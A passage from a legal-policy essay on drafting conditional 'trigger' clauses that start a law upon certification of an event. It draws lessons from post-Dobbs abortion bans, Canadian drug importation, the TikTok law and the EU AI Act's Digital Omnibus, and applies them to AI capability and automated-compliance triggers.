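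The amendment improved the trigger by requiring bans in three states from a list of five. The earlier clause referred to "a number of states" and didn't specify a census. California alone had more than 30 million people, so lawyers could have argued over whether one state was enough. The new wording avoids these problems, but lawyers could still argue over what counts as a ban on ethanol fuel, for instance if Vermont banned it only at large filling stations.

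The amendment also left the starting date unclear. The ban could not take effect "until" three states had passed their laws, and the commissioner had to report this, but the text did not make the ban depend on the report. If the third state acted in March and the commissioner noticed in June, a petrol station that sold ethanol fuel in April might or might not have broken the law.

The clause sensibly counted states that had "enacted" bans, whether or not those bans were in force. Suppose Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Connecticut each passed a ban that would take effect only once the other three states' bans counted. If only bans in force counted, none of the four could ever take effect, because each would depend on the others. Counting enacted bans means that all four would take effect as soon as the last state passed its law.

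States could use the same device for AI, since a legislature may fear that developers will avoid a state that regulates alone. California, New York and Illinois have frontier-model laws with the same compute threshold but different duties. If a fourth state's law took effect only once three other states had "similar" laws, its official would have to decide whether these qualify. The legislature would do better to name the statutes or list the duties that another state's law must contain.

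### A court judgment

On 24 June 2022, the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Thirteen states already had abortion bans written to take effect after such a ruling. The bans are useful to a drafter because thirteen legislatures had tried to describe much the same event, and a single ruling tested all their wordings.

Seven of the thirteen bans needed a certification or formal notice to start, and in some of those states the attorney general was not the person, or not the only person, who could give it. The bans in Idaho, Tennessee and Texas started a fixed time after the Court's judgment, whether or not anyone certified anything. Press accounts disagreed about how the bans worked. The 19th, a news outlet, reported two weeks after the ruling that three bans had started at once and that the other ten needed a certification from the state's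 attorney general.

| State | When the ban took effect under its text | Who had to certify |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, Louisiana, South Dakota | At once, on the Supreme Court's decision | Nobody |
| Idaho, Tennessee, Texas | 30 days after the Court's judgment | Nobody |
| Arkansas, Oklahoma | On certification | Attorney general |
| Missouri | On notice to the revisor of statutes | Attorney general, governor or legislature |
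| Utah | On certification to a legislative committee | The legislature's general counsel |
| Wyoming | 5 days after certification | Governor, on the attorney general's advice |
| Mississippi | 10 days after publication of the finding | Attorney general |
| North Dakota | 30 days after certification | Attorney general |

Officials who wanted the abortion bans mostly certified quickly. Arkansas Attorney General Leslie Rutledge did so within hours of the ruling, according to KASU's *Arkansas AG Rutledge certifies trigger law allowing enforcement of abortion ban* (2022). Nobody had much reason to question the timing, because the Arkansas clause required only that the Court had overruled *Roe*, which anyone could confirm by that afternoon.

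North Dakota's attorney general, Drew Wrigley, acted almost as fast and certified too early. WDAY Radio's *Wrigley certifies trigger laws making abortions illegal in North Dakota* reports that he certified on the Tuesday after the ruling, so that the bans would start on 28 July, and told a radio programme it was "crystal clear" that the condition had been met. But the clause that the North Dakota Legislature passed in 2019 required him to certify "the issuance of the judgment" in the Supreme Court's decision. A judgment is a separate document from an opinion. The Court publishes its opinion on the day it announces a decision, but it normally sends out its judgment only after the losing side has had 25 days to ask for a rehearing. In *Dobbs* it sent out the judgment on 26 July.

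A state judge therefore held in late July that Wrigley had certified too early. Wrigley had to certify again, which moved the effective date to 26 August. Before then, the judge blocked the main ban while a challenge under the state constitution went ahead. Nobody doubted what the Supreme Court had decided or that it would refuse a rehearing, but the state lost a month because Wrigley had certified an event that had not yet happened.

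The word "judgment" gave clinics and patients more warning, and Idaho, Tennessee and Texas used it too, but nobody could calculate the starting date in advance. The news site The 19th expected the judgment on 20 July at the earliest, and it came on 26 July. After a further 30-day delay, the bans in those three states began on 25 August, two months after the opinion.

Louisiana did not require an official to certify the event. The legislature had passed a conditional abortion ban in 2006 and by 2022 had added others with different terms. Clinics sued, arguing that the law was too vague because nobody could tell which ban had taken effect or exactly what it prohibited. Judges suspended enforcement on and off until the end of July. Their challenge did not stop Louisiana from eventually enforcing its ban, but a signed certificate identifying the sections in force would have answered much of the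 clinics' argument on the first day.

Mississippi's attorney general, Lynn Fitch, had to find that the Supreme Court had overruled *Roe* and, as the Press Register reported, that it was "reasonably probable" that the Court would uphold the state's ban as constitutional. Fitch reasoned that the ban would survive because *Dobbs* required courts to apply their most lenient test, which requires only a rational basis for a law. The prediction was sound and easy to make, since *Dobbs* had itself upheld a Mississippi abortion law. After a narrower ruling, two honest officials could have read the same opinion and predicted opposite results.

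The second finding also covered only the Supreme Court, so it could not establish that no other legal obstacles remained. Mississippi's last abortion clinic challenged the ban in state court, citing a 1998 decision that had found a right to abortion in the state constitution. Fitch's certificate had not addressed that challenge. The judge refused to block the ban, but clinics in Utah won a temporary block with a similar argument.

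### Events that come with no document

Each trigger discussed so far appears in a record that another institution routinely produces. A statistics office publishes a rate, a legislature publishes an act, and a court issues a judgment. No such record marks the day an AI model becomes dangerous, or the day technical standards become good enough for companies to follow.

One response is to use numerical thresholds instead of a capability. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes rules for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. An official could check these thresholds against company records, but they are a proxy and can miss a dangerous model from a smaller firm.

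Alternatively, the legislature could create the missing document. A statute that names a fixed test could also require a named laboratory to publish a signed result, and make that result the trigger event. The certifying official would then have almost as little to decide as a labor official reading an unemployment rate. Scientists would make the difficult judgement instead, though the capability would be no easier to measure, and the official, the developers and the courts would have a single document to consult.

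### Drafting rules

The clause should first name the document that proves the event. Louisiana's law named none, so clinics and prosecutors had to work out the state of the law from a Supreme Court opinion and several overlapping statutes. An AI law that takes effect "when a model can carry out a cyberattack" would have the same weakness. A better wording is "when the laboratory publishes a final report stating that a model has completed eight of the ten tasks in Schedule 1". If the document is a statistic, the clause should also identify the series and the release, and say what happens if no figure is published one month.

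The certificate should go to whoever publishes the legal code. Before *Dobbs*, readers who looked up the Arkansas ban in Justia's *2020 Arkansas Code* (2020) found the full text under the heading "Effective if contingency in Acts 2019, No. 180, § 2 is met". To learn whether the ban applied, they had to look up that section of the act and then find out whether the attorney general had certified the contingency. North Dakota's clause sends the certificate to the legislative council, and the Maine bill would have sent the notice to the Revisor, so that those offices could update the code on the right day.

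*The moment* needs to be defined as carefully as the event, as North Dakota found. An AI capability has at least five possible dates: when the developer finishes training, when the laboratory runs the test, when it signs the report, when the official certifies, and when the government publishes the certificate. Months could separate the first from the last. Publication is the safest choice because it is the only date every developer can see, and the clause can count a fixed number of days from it. The clause should also state outright that the official cannot certify before the proving document exists.

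"In whole or in part" is a phrase to avoid. It appears in both North Dakota clauses and, according to the American Society for Reproductive Medicine's *Arkansas State Summary*, in the Arkansas one. It caused no harm in 2022 only because the Supreme Court overruled *Roe* completely. Chief Justice Roberts would have upheld Mississippi's ban on abortion after 15 weeks and gone no further. If a majority had agreed with him, an Arkansas official could have certified that the Court had overruled *Roe* in part, and so started a near-total abortion ban that the Court had not permitted. Opponents would have replied that the clause also required the ruling to restore the state's authority to prohibit abortion, and a judge would have had to decide. South Dakota's legislature handled this better by making its ban take effect only when the Supreme Court recognised that states could prohibit abortion at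 all stages of pregnancy, which was the power the ban needed.

The phrase "in part" would do more harm in an AI law, because models usually learn to do some parts of a task before others. A model that can do "part" of the work of making a pathogen might only be able to order the lab equipment. If a law takes effect when technical standards are complete "in part", the first of thirty standards could be enough to trigger it. The drafter should specify how much is enough as a number.

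Mississippi's second finding suggests another rule, that the official should have to certify only that the event has occurred, not predict how courts will rule. An official who must predict a ruling has to take a public legal position before anyone has sued, and opponents can then attack the prediction as well as the law. Legislators who worry that part of an AI statute may be unconstitutional can instead provide that the rest stays in force if a court strikes that part down.

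Finally, the clause should specify whether the trigger can reverse. The Extended Benefits rule includes a test for switching off and a minimum period for staying on or off, and a law tied to unemployment should do the same. The North Dakota clauses do not cover a later reversal by the Supreme Court. A capability threshold is different because developers are unlikely to lose the ability to build a capable model, so a law that switched off whenever the latest model scored lower would make little sense. But the laboratory may discover that it scored a test wrongly, or that someone had given the model the answers. An AI law should therefore let the official withdraw a certificate when the evidence for it was false, as President Madison had to withdraw the 1809 proclamation. It should also set a deadline for withdrawal and specify what happens to companies that broke the rules while the certificate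 was in force.

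## Choosing the official and making sure a decision is made

The law doesn't take effect until an official signs the certificate, however well the drafter words the trigger event. Signing too early caused a month's delay in North Dakota in 2022, but not signing at all can cause a much longer one. Congress passed a law in 2003 to let pharmacists and wholesalers import medicines from Canada, and no health secretary made the necessary certification until 2020.

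### The candidates

| Who certifies | Expertise | Independence | Accountability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected attorney general | Good on court rulings, poor on science | Free of the governor, but not of the next election | Directly to voters | Days |
| Department head | Has staff scientists | Low, since the president or governor can usually dismiss them | Through the president or governor | Weeks or months |
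| President or governor | Relies on advisers | None from politics | Directly to voters | Days, if willing |
| Independent agency | Has specialist staff | Fairly high, if members serve fixed terms | Weak | Months, since members must vote |
| Expert panel | Highest | High, unless members depend on the industry | Very weak | Months |
| Legislative committee | Low | None from party politics | To voters | Slow, and often out of session |

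The best choice of official depends on the event. It made sense for an attorney general to certify that the Supreme Court had overruled *Roe v. Wade*, but attorneys general have no special expertise in judging whether an AI model can help someone make a pathogen. Scientists could judge that better, but voters cannot remove a panel of scientists, and under the US Constitution the people who exercise significant federal power must generally be properly appointed officers.

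The usual solution is to have experts report on whether the event has happened and an official sign the certificate. Congress did this in 1922 with the Tariff Commission and the president. If the law requires the experts to publish their report, a dishonest certificate is also easier to spot, because anyone can compare it with the report.

It is harder to make the official independent. A department head is likely to sign or withhold the certification as the president wishes. Independent agencies can better resist pressure from the president, but they are a riskier choice in federal law because Justice Kavanaugh warned in 2025 about delegating power to them.

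### Certification by the legislature itself

Legislators who distrust the executive may want to certify the event themselves or have a committee do it. In federal law this would probably be unconstitutional under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Congress had let either house cancel, by a simple resolution, an executive decision to let a deportable immigrant stay in the country. The Court struck down this "legislative veto" 7–2. According to Teaching American History's *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Chadha*, Chief Justice Burger reasoned that the veto was itself a legislative act. Like any law, it therefore required "passage by a majority of both Houses and presentment to the President" (quoted in Ballotpedia's *Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) v. Chadha*).

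A committee vote that started an AI law would change every developer's legal duties without either of those steps. Finding the fact that starts a law, as President Madison did in 1810, is part of carrying the law out, so describing the vote as fact-finding would not solve the problem. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not give the work of carrying out a law to an official whom it can remove, and giving it to a committee of its own members would be even harder to defend.

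Powell (1983) agreed with the result in *INS v. Chadha* but was uneasy about the breadth of the reasoning, because Congress had put legislative vetoes in "literally hundreds of statutes" since the 1930s. Justice White dissented, arguing that modern government needs more flexibility.

Congress can still keep a check on the official by enacting a law. *Public Law 118-50* (2024) froze Russian state assets in the United States until the president certifies that the fighting in Ukraine has stopped and that Russia has paid compensation or joined a scheme to pay it. The president must also give Congress 30 days' notice before releasing any asset, and Congress can block the release by enacting a joint resolution in that time. This avoids the defect identified in *Chadha* because a joint resolution goes to the president like any bill. But that also makes the check weak, because a president who wants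 to release the assets will veto the resolution, and Congress then needs two-thirds of each house to override the veto.

*Chadha* interprets the federal Constitution and does not bind the states. Alaska's supreme court struck down a legislative veto of agency rules in 1980, while Idaho's upheld one in 1990. Missouri's conditional abortion ban let the legislature give the notice that put it into effect, and Utah's gave that job to the legislature's lawyer. But North Dakota's attorney general rejected the role that the 1995 banking bill gave to legislators. A state drafter has to check the local cases before giving legislators any part in the certification beyond receiving a copy.

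### Medicines from Canada

Americans often pay far more than Canadians for the same medicine, but US law makes it very hard for anyone except the manufacturer to import it. Congress passed a law in 2000 to let others import medicines, and replaced it in December 2003. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 384* (2022), the new version takes effect "only if" the health secretary certifies to Congress that imports will pose no additional risk to public health and safety and will significantly reduce costs for American consumers. The law does not require the secretary to make this decision, and it sets no deadline.

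Secretaries of both parties declined to certify. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts the history in *Pharmaceutical Research & Manufacturers of America v. Department of Health & Human Services* (2023). In December 2000, Donna Shalala told President Clinton that "serious flaws and loopholes" in the first version of the law made it impossible to show that imported drugs would be safe and save money. In 2004, a departmental task force concluded that legal imports would probably increase risk somewhat. In 2018, Secretary Alex Azar called drug importation a "gimmick."

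These officials may have been following the law rather than obstructing it. The "no additional risk" standard rules out any increase in risk, however large the savings, so a secretary who accepted the task force's findings could not honestly have signed. Congress could instead have asked whether the benefits outweighed the risks, which is roughly the test it set for a secretary who wants to end the programme.

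Azar changed course, and the department proposed a rule in December 2019. President Trump ordered it to complete the rule in July 2020, a few months before an election, and Azar certified both conditions on 23 September. But the letter to Congress from the Department of Health and Human Services (2020) limited the certification to imports under the new rule. States and tribes could propose import programmes, but each would have to show that its own plan was safe and would save money. In effect, Azar certified that the conditions would be met because the department would reject any programme that did not meet them.

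This was probably not the finding Congress had asked for. In *Importation of Prescription Drugs* (2020), the rule that accompanied the certification, the Food and Drug Administration wrote that it was "unable to estimate the cost savings" because it did not know which drugs the programmes would import, in what quantities or how much cheaper they would be. The secretary had nonetheless certified that the savings would be significant. Azar also started only part of the law, leaving a separate provision, on imports by individuals for their own use, out of force until a later certification. A drafter who wants the whole law to start at once should therefore forbid partial certification.

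Drug makers and their allies sued, but in February 2023 the court dismissed the case because the agency had not yet approved any state's programme and nobody faced a concrete harm. The agency approved Florida's plan in 2024 and Colorado's in 2026. CBS News' *FDA approves Colorado imports of low-cost medications from Canada* reports that the 100,000-square-foot warehouse Florida built for the medicines sits unused, and that Canada may be reluctant to part with drugs its own patients need. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Go to Canada’* (2026) reported that neither state had imported any medicines by October 2026. The certification had brought the law into force, but imports still depended on two rounds of agency approval and on willing sellers abroad. An AI law avoids this problem if its duties apply directly to developers once the official has certified the event.

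The procedure for switching the programme off was badly timed too. A secretary could end it only by certifying, after a formal hearing and on evidence gathered since the rule took effect, that its benefits did not outweigh its harms. The secretary had to do so between 12 and 18 months after the rule took effect, which meant between 30 November 2021 and the end of May 2022. No programme had been approved by then, so there were no imports to gather evidence from. Congress had assumed that imports would begin soon after the original certification. A drafter should count such a period from the first day the law actually affects somebody.

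### The TikTok extension

In the drug law a certification started the programme. Congress used one for the opposite purpose in the TikTok law, which was part of the same 2024 act as the Russian assets provision. The law barred app stores and internet hosts from carrying TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The ban would start 270 days after enactment, on 19 January 2025, without anyone's signature. The president could postpone it once, by up to 90 days, by certifying three facts to Congress:

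- a path to a qualifying sale had been identified;
- there was evidence of significant progress towards that sale;
- binding legal agreements to complete it were in place.

President Biden did not enforce the ban on its first day, which was also his last full day in office. Two senior Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts, said there was no legal basis for an extension, according to an interview on Alabama Public Radio (2025). On 20 January President Trump signed an order, *Application of Protecting Americans From Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act to TikTok* (White House, 2025), that contained no certification. In it, he told the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days and to send the companies letters saying they had not broken it. Just Security pointed out that he did not claim in the order to be relying on the extension clause.

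Apple and Google had removed TikTok from their app stores, and they restored it only after Attorney General Pam Bondi sent the letters in February. They had good reason to wait, because the law allowed a penalty of up to $5,000 per user, a theoretical maximum of $850 billion for TikTok's 170 million American users. Trump renewed the order in April and June. NOTUS's *‘I Just Want Finality’* reported that Senate Republicans said the administration had not briefed them on any plan for a sale.

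Brookings' *The TikTok ban that wasn’t* persuasively argues that Trump promised not to enforce the law, rather than sign what would amount to a false certification, because promises were "cheaper". In her letters, Bondi went further and argued that the law could not override the president's powers over national security and foreign affairs. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government’s Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, replies that Congress has its own power over foreign commerce and that the law was too clear to contain an unwritten exception. Rozenshtein also doubts that the letters would bind a later administration, so the companies took a risk by relying on them.

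In September 2025 Trump made a different finding that the law called for, that a planned sale would end Chinese control of TikTok. Klonick and Rozenshtein (2025), in *A TikTok 'Deal'?*, questioned whether the sale met the law's terms, because ByteDance would license its recommendation algorithm to the new company and the law forbade cooperation over the algorithm. Outsiders could not settle the question, because the law required only that the president make the determination, as the Center for American Progress complained in *Congress Must Demand the Full Details of the TikTok Deal*, and nobody had to publish the terms. The companies could still cite the president's finding as a defence. The sale closed on 22 January 2026, nine months after the longest lawful extension would have ended (Axios, *TikTok divestiture deal closes*, 2026).

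President Trump bypassed the certification clause even though it was tightly drafted. He could do this because only the attorney general could enforce the ban, and his order cited this to warn states and private parties against trying to enforce it themselves. An official who opposes a conditional AI law can likewise stop it by not certifying the event, or by not enforcing the law once it takes effect. To guard against nonenforcement, a legislature can let others, such as state attorneys general, enforce the law.

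### Remedies for an official who will not decide

The obvious way to make sure the official decides is to set a deadline that a court can enforce. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how U.S. federal agencies make decisions, a court can compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges can use this power only to order a specific action that the law requires. Environmental groups wanted the government to protect possible wilderness areas in Utah from off-road vehicles, because it had a duty not to "impair" the land. The Court unanimously refused to order this because the duty left officials to decide how to meet it.

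A court could not have forced a health secretary to certify under the drug law, because that law did not require a decision. If a law does set a date, a court can order the official to decide but generally cannot dictate the answer, so an official who opposes the law can comply by deciding that the event has not happened. A court can do much more when the finding is ministerial, meaning that it leaves the official nothing to judge. Suppose the statute reads: "The secretary shall certify within 30 days after the laboratory reports that a model has completed eight of the ten tasks." Once the laboratory has reported that result, a court could order the secretary to sign the certification.

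If the law requires a decision but sets no date, judges use the six TRAC factors to decide whether the official has taken too long. The factors are named after *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC*, which the federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1984. The time taken must follow a "rule of reason", and any timetable from Congress helps to define what is reasonable. Judges tolerate less delay when human health is at stake than when only money is. They also weigh the agency's competing priorities and the harm that the delay causes, and they can find a delay unreasonable without finding bad faith. Courts have often tolerated delays of several years under this test, which could make an AI law useless, so it is much safer for the law to set a fixed number of days.

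Even a well-drafted deadline faces two other obstacles. The president is not an "agency" under the Act, as the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), so a drafter who wants this remedy should name a department head. Someone must also have the right to sue. Developers could easily show that an AI law affects them, but they benefit when the official makes no decision. The people the law protects face a risk they share with everyone else, which federal courts rarely accept as a reason to hear a case.

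A deadline does not stop an official who is eager to start the law from certifying the event too early, and it may even give the official an excuse to sign on weak evidence. The statute should therefore also set the earliest point at which the official can certify the event, such as the publication of the laboratory's report.

Another remedy is to require the official to publish reasons. An official who opposes the law would have to state regularly, perhaps every six months, why the event had not happened, and a written refusal would give a court something to review. Such reasons can also be useful to legislators, as when Shalala's letter told Congress what she thought was wrong with the law. But a hostile official with room for judgement can usually write something plausible. The requirement may do more to restrain an official who is eager to certify, if it covers decisions to certify as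 well as refusals. If Azar had been required to set out the evidence for each condition, he would have had to explain how the savings could be significant when nobody could estimate them.

A default rule is the strongest remedy for an official who makes no decision, because nobody has to sue. The simplest version is a backstop date, when the law starts even without a certification. The European Commission included one in its 2025 proposal on AI standards. A backstop date works less well for a capability threshold, because the law might start when no model is dangerous. A legislature could instead provide that the law starts 30 days after the laboratory publishes a report that a model has passed the test, unless the official objects in writing and explains the report's flaws. Officials could then neither block the law by doing nothing nor start it without the report. A government that opposed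 the law could still cut the laboratory's budget or tell it not to run the test, so the law should fund the tests in advance and name a second laboratory.

The number of signatures required also matters. The repeal of the ban on openly gay service members needed three, so no official could have started it alone, but any one of them could have blocked it. Missouri let any one of three authorities start its abortion ban, so no single one could block it. Legislators should copy Missouri if they mainly fear inaction, and require several signatures if they mainly fear haste. But the officials who sign may take office years later, and legislators cannot know their views on AI. That is a good reason to put more effort into the report that the official must act on than into guessing who will sign.

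## AI rules that wait until compliance is practicable

Two activation schemes delay a rule until companies can follow it, rather than until a danger appears. One is the European Commission's 2025 proposal on technical standards. The other, the automatability trigger, waits for cheap compliance software. Legal researchers Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier suggested it in January 2026.

### The Commission's proposal

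The AI Act puts some of its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems, which come in two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as software that screens job applicants or helps border officials. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, which cover AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices and lifts. Companies that supply either kind must, among other things, control the quality of their training data, document how the system works and make sure people can oversee it. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems.

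These duties are broad, and companies were counting on *harmonised standards* to translate them into specific technical requirements. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply. Without one, the company has to decide for itself how much human oversight is enough, and the regulator may disagree. By late 2025 the standards were behind schedule, and some governments had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules.

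The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), published on 19 November, proposed tying the start of the high-risk duties in Chapter III to a Commission decision "confirming that adequate measures in support of compliance with Chapter III are available". The duties would start six months after the decision for Annex III systems and twelve months after it for Annex I systems. With or without a decision, they would start at the latest on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

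The backstop was well drafted because it covered both a missing decision and a late one. The definition of the trigger event was much weaker. Whether support is "adequate" is a matter of opinion, and the article did not list the measures that had to exist. A recital, which explains an EU law but does not bind anyone, added only that they "may include" harmonised standards, common specifications and Commission guidelines. The Commission writes its own guidelines and can adopt common specifications, so it could have produced the event and then certified it. It could have declared its guidelines adequate while the standards were unfinished if it wanted the rules to start early, or waited for the last standard if it preferred delay.

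The clause also set no deadline for the Commission's decision, and it counted the six months from the decision's adoption, not its publication. One decision covered everything from exam software to lifts, even though the standards for different subjects might be ready at different times.

The backstops limited the harm these faults could do. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. If it had still contained the trigger, a decision that day would have started the Annex III duties on 27 January 2027, about ten months before the backstop. A decision from 2 June 2027 on would have made no difference to Annex III. The Commission could therefore have brought these duties forward by at most about ten months, and probably by less, because the standards were late.

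### Why EU lawmakers chose fixed dates

Ten months still matter to a company that has to plan. In *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), a note published in December, the law firm William Fry told clients that nobody knew when the standards would be in place, when the Commission would decide or whether the proposal would pass, and recommended that they keep preparing. A cautious company has to be ready for the earliest possible start, so a trigger saves it little money if the start comes late.

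Business groups disagreed about the trigger, as Niestadt (2026) reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. SME United, which represents small firms, thought the link to standards was necessary because its members had to be able to rely on the standards. Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent telecoms companies, wanted a longer wait, until one year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for fixed dates instead. This division is unsurprising, because a large company can pay lawyers to interpret a vague duty and mainly wants to know the deadline, while a small company may be unable to comply at all without a standard.

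Consumer and civil rights groups opposed any delay. They saw both a trigger and a later date as ways of postponing protection.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, backed fixed dates on 13 March 2026. Parliament's two lead committees did the same five days later, by 101 votes to 9, to provide "predictability and legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. A draft opinion from a third committee, legal affairs, had also rejected the "floating" dates, VinciWorks' *The Digital Omnibus isn't a way to just buy time* reports. The full Parliament approved its position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). Both institutions had dropped the trigger by then, so it was not in dispute when their negotiators reached a deal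 on 7 May.

They were also short of time. Unless an amendment took effect before the old date of 2 August 2026, companies would face the duties without the standards. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE called this a "compliance cliff" in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), and complained that the deadline was distorting the debate. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* reports that the Council gave its final approval on 29 June and that the text appeared on 24 July. It took effect three days later, six days before the old date.

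The final law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The Commission had proposed the same dates as backstops, so by removing the trigger, lawmakers ruled out only an earlier start. If the standards are ready in early 2027, a job applicant rejected by biased software that autumn will lack protection that the Commission's version could have provided.

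The opposite risk is that the standards will still be missing in December 2027. The duties will then apply anyway, as SME United feared, though they would also have applied on that date under the Commission's version. The new law deals with this risk by putting pressure on the Commission. A recital calls for it to have support measures in place "in due time", and a binding article requires it to publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how the AI rules fit with product-safety law. A drafter can copy this arrangement by fixing the law's starting date and giving the official an earlier deadline for making compliance possible. It works only if the official meets that deadline, since companies have to comply either way.

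Fixed dates were a reasonable choice because the trigger was vague and could bring the start forward by only a few months. But they are less certain than their supporters suggested. The old date of 2 August 2026 was also fixed, and lawmakers moved it less than a week beforehand. If companies have no standards to follow in the autumn of 2027, they may well expect another postponement. With a trigger and a backstop, they would at least have known from the beginning what could change the date.

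### A trigger based on cheap compliance

O'Keefe and Frazier generally place themselves on opposite sides of the argument over how strictly to regulate AI, but in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* they agree that the cost of complying with a rule should affect when it starts. California estimated that companies would spend about $55 billion on initial compliance with its 2018 privacy law. Legislators usually protect small firms by exempting them, for example with a compute threshold, but this doesn't lower the cost for firms still covered.

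The two researchers expect AI agents to take over much of the compliance work, such as testing models, watching for security incidents and filing reports. A rule that takes effect only after this happens avoids the higher compliance costs of earlier years. They also argue that passing such a law early would encourage software companies to build compliance tools sooner, because the companies would know there will be a market for them.

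Their example is a bill that would fine anyone who exports the weights of certain AI models without permission. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.) The bill covers a model if training it took more than $10 million worth of computing and if it could help a person without advanced training in synthetic biology to engineer a pathogen. To be covered, the model must raise that person's chance of success by 50 percent, or halve the cost, compared with what the person could do using the internet. A firm would need expensive human experts to find out whether its model met this test. The bill would therefore start one month after the Secretary of Commerce, "in their reasonable discretion", determined that an automated system existed that could do four things:

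- determine whether the bill covered a given model;
- do so with a false positive rate and a false negative rate of no more than 1 percent each;
- be available to all the regulated firms on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per evaluation;
- produce a summary that a person could easily understand and check.

O'Keefe and Frazier offer this clause as an illustration and leave the proper drafting to others. It is still the most complete of its kind for AI, but each part raises a problem that a drafter would have to solve.

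The secretary does not have to look for a qualifying testing system or decide by any date. Health secretaries had the same freedom under the 2003 law on importing medicines, which stayed dormant for almost 17 years. This discretion is unnecessary when the statute already specifies an error rate and a price. The clause could instead say that the secretary "shall decide within 90 days" after the maker of a testing system applies for approval. The maker would have a product to sell, so it would have a reason to apply and to complain about delay. It would probably also find it easier than members of the public to sue over a missed deadline, because it would be losing sales.

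**Error rates.** A false positive is a harmless model that the system flags as dangerous, and a false negative is a dangerous model that it clears. Even with a 1 percent limit on errors, most alarms could be false. If firms test 1,000 models and five are dangerous, the system would catch nearly all five but also flag about ten harmless ones, so two-thirds of its alarms would be false. This is a good reason for the human check in the last item.

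The bill's threshold is also ambiguous, so a system could be 99 percent accurate under one reading and useless under the other. If a novice has a 2 percent chance of making a pathogen with the internet alone, an increase of "50 percent" could mean a rise to 3 percent or to 52 percent.

The secretary checks the price against the cap only once, before the law takes effect. A year later, when firms have no choice but to buy, the seller could charge $50,000. The researchers say that their design guarantees low compliance costs throughout the life of a rule, but this clause guarantees them only on the day of the determination. A drafter could require at least two competing sellers, or suspend the duty to test while no system is available below the cap.

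The cap also covers only the cost of finding out whether the law applies. That is enough for an export ban, which requires little more of a firm than not sending its model weights abroad. Other AI laws might require guards at a data centre, tests by human experts or a six-month wait before release, and the paper acknowledges that software cannot make these much cheaper. If a law with such duties waited until *all* its compliance costs were low, it might never take effect. The trigger should therefore specify the tasks that software must be able to do.

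O'Keefe and Frazier's trigger does not test for danger, and dangerous AI abilities may arrive before compliance becomes cheap. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore conclude that the trigger's value depends heavily on whether policymakers are more afraid of regulating too early or too late.

In the paper's example, the danger would almost certainly arrive before the law took effect. Measuring the system's false negative rate requires running it on models that really are dangerous, and confirming a rate as low as 1 percent takes hundreds of them. Unless the secretary accepted substitutes, such as many variants of one model, no system could qualify until long after the first dangerous model existed. The companies best able to build the system may also be the AI developers the law would regulate, which would give them a reason not to hurry. The paper suggests subsidies and advance purchase commitments,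 which would strengthen the incentive to build the system but would not supply the dangerous models needed to test it.

The trigger makes more sense for rules whose delay would do limited harm, such as a duty to publish standard reports. If export controls on models that help to make pathogens took effect a few months late, anyone could lawfully export such a model in the meantime, which could cause a disaster that no later rule could undo.

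### Notice periods

The Commission offered companies six or twelve months' notice, and O'Keefe and Frazier suggest one month. Both periods could be right, because the notice should match the work remaining. A medical-device company may have to redesign its product and have an outside body assess it. An AI developer that can buy an approved testing system for $10,000 needs only enough time to buy and run it.

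Advance notice can also help companies avoid a law that exempts existing products. The AI Act's high-risk duties generally do not apply to a system that was on the market before the duties started, unless its maker later changes the design significantly. The 2026 amendment makes clear that selling one unit in time is enough to exempt later units of the same model. Under the Commission's trigger, companies would have had six or twelve months after the decision to get their products onto the market and avoid the duties. Fixed dates also let companies do this, and give them more time.

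This may be an acceptable trade-off for a smooth start with ordinary products, but it would be a serious mistake in a law on dangerous AI models. A developer could use the notice period to release the model that triggered the law, and that model would then be permanently exempt. Such a law should cover existing models and give their developers a set time to comply. It could also impose the simplest and most urgent duties, such as protecting the weights from theft, on the day the official issues the certificate.

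### Early, late and missing certifications

The table shows how both designs work if certification comes early, late or never. The European rows cover Annex III systems and assume that the trigger had become law in July 2026. The automatability rows assume a law passed on 1 January 2027. O'Keefe and Frazier's clause has no backstop, so the table adds a backstop date of 1 July 2028.

| Design | Official certifies on | Start without a backstop | Start with a backstop |
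|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Omnibus | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 1 April 2027 |
| Digital Omnibus | 1 October 2027 | 1 April 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| Digital Omnibus | Never | Never | 2 December 2027 |
| Automatability trigger | 1 June 2027 | 1 July 2027 | 1 July 2027 |
| Automatability trigger | 1 December 2028 | 1 January 2029 | 1 July 2028 |
| Automatability trigger | Never | Never | 1 July 2028 |

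A backstop makes no difference when the official certifies early. When the official is late, the backstop brings the start forward by four months in the European case and six in the other. It also shortens the notice companies get after a late certification. If the decision had come on 1 October 2027, they would have had two months instead of six. That is fair because they would have known the final date all along, but the statute has to specify which date prevails, as the Commission's text did.

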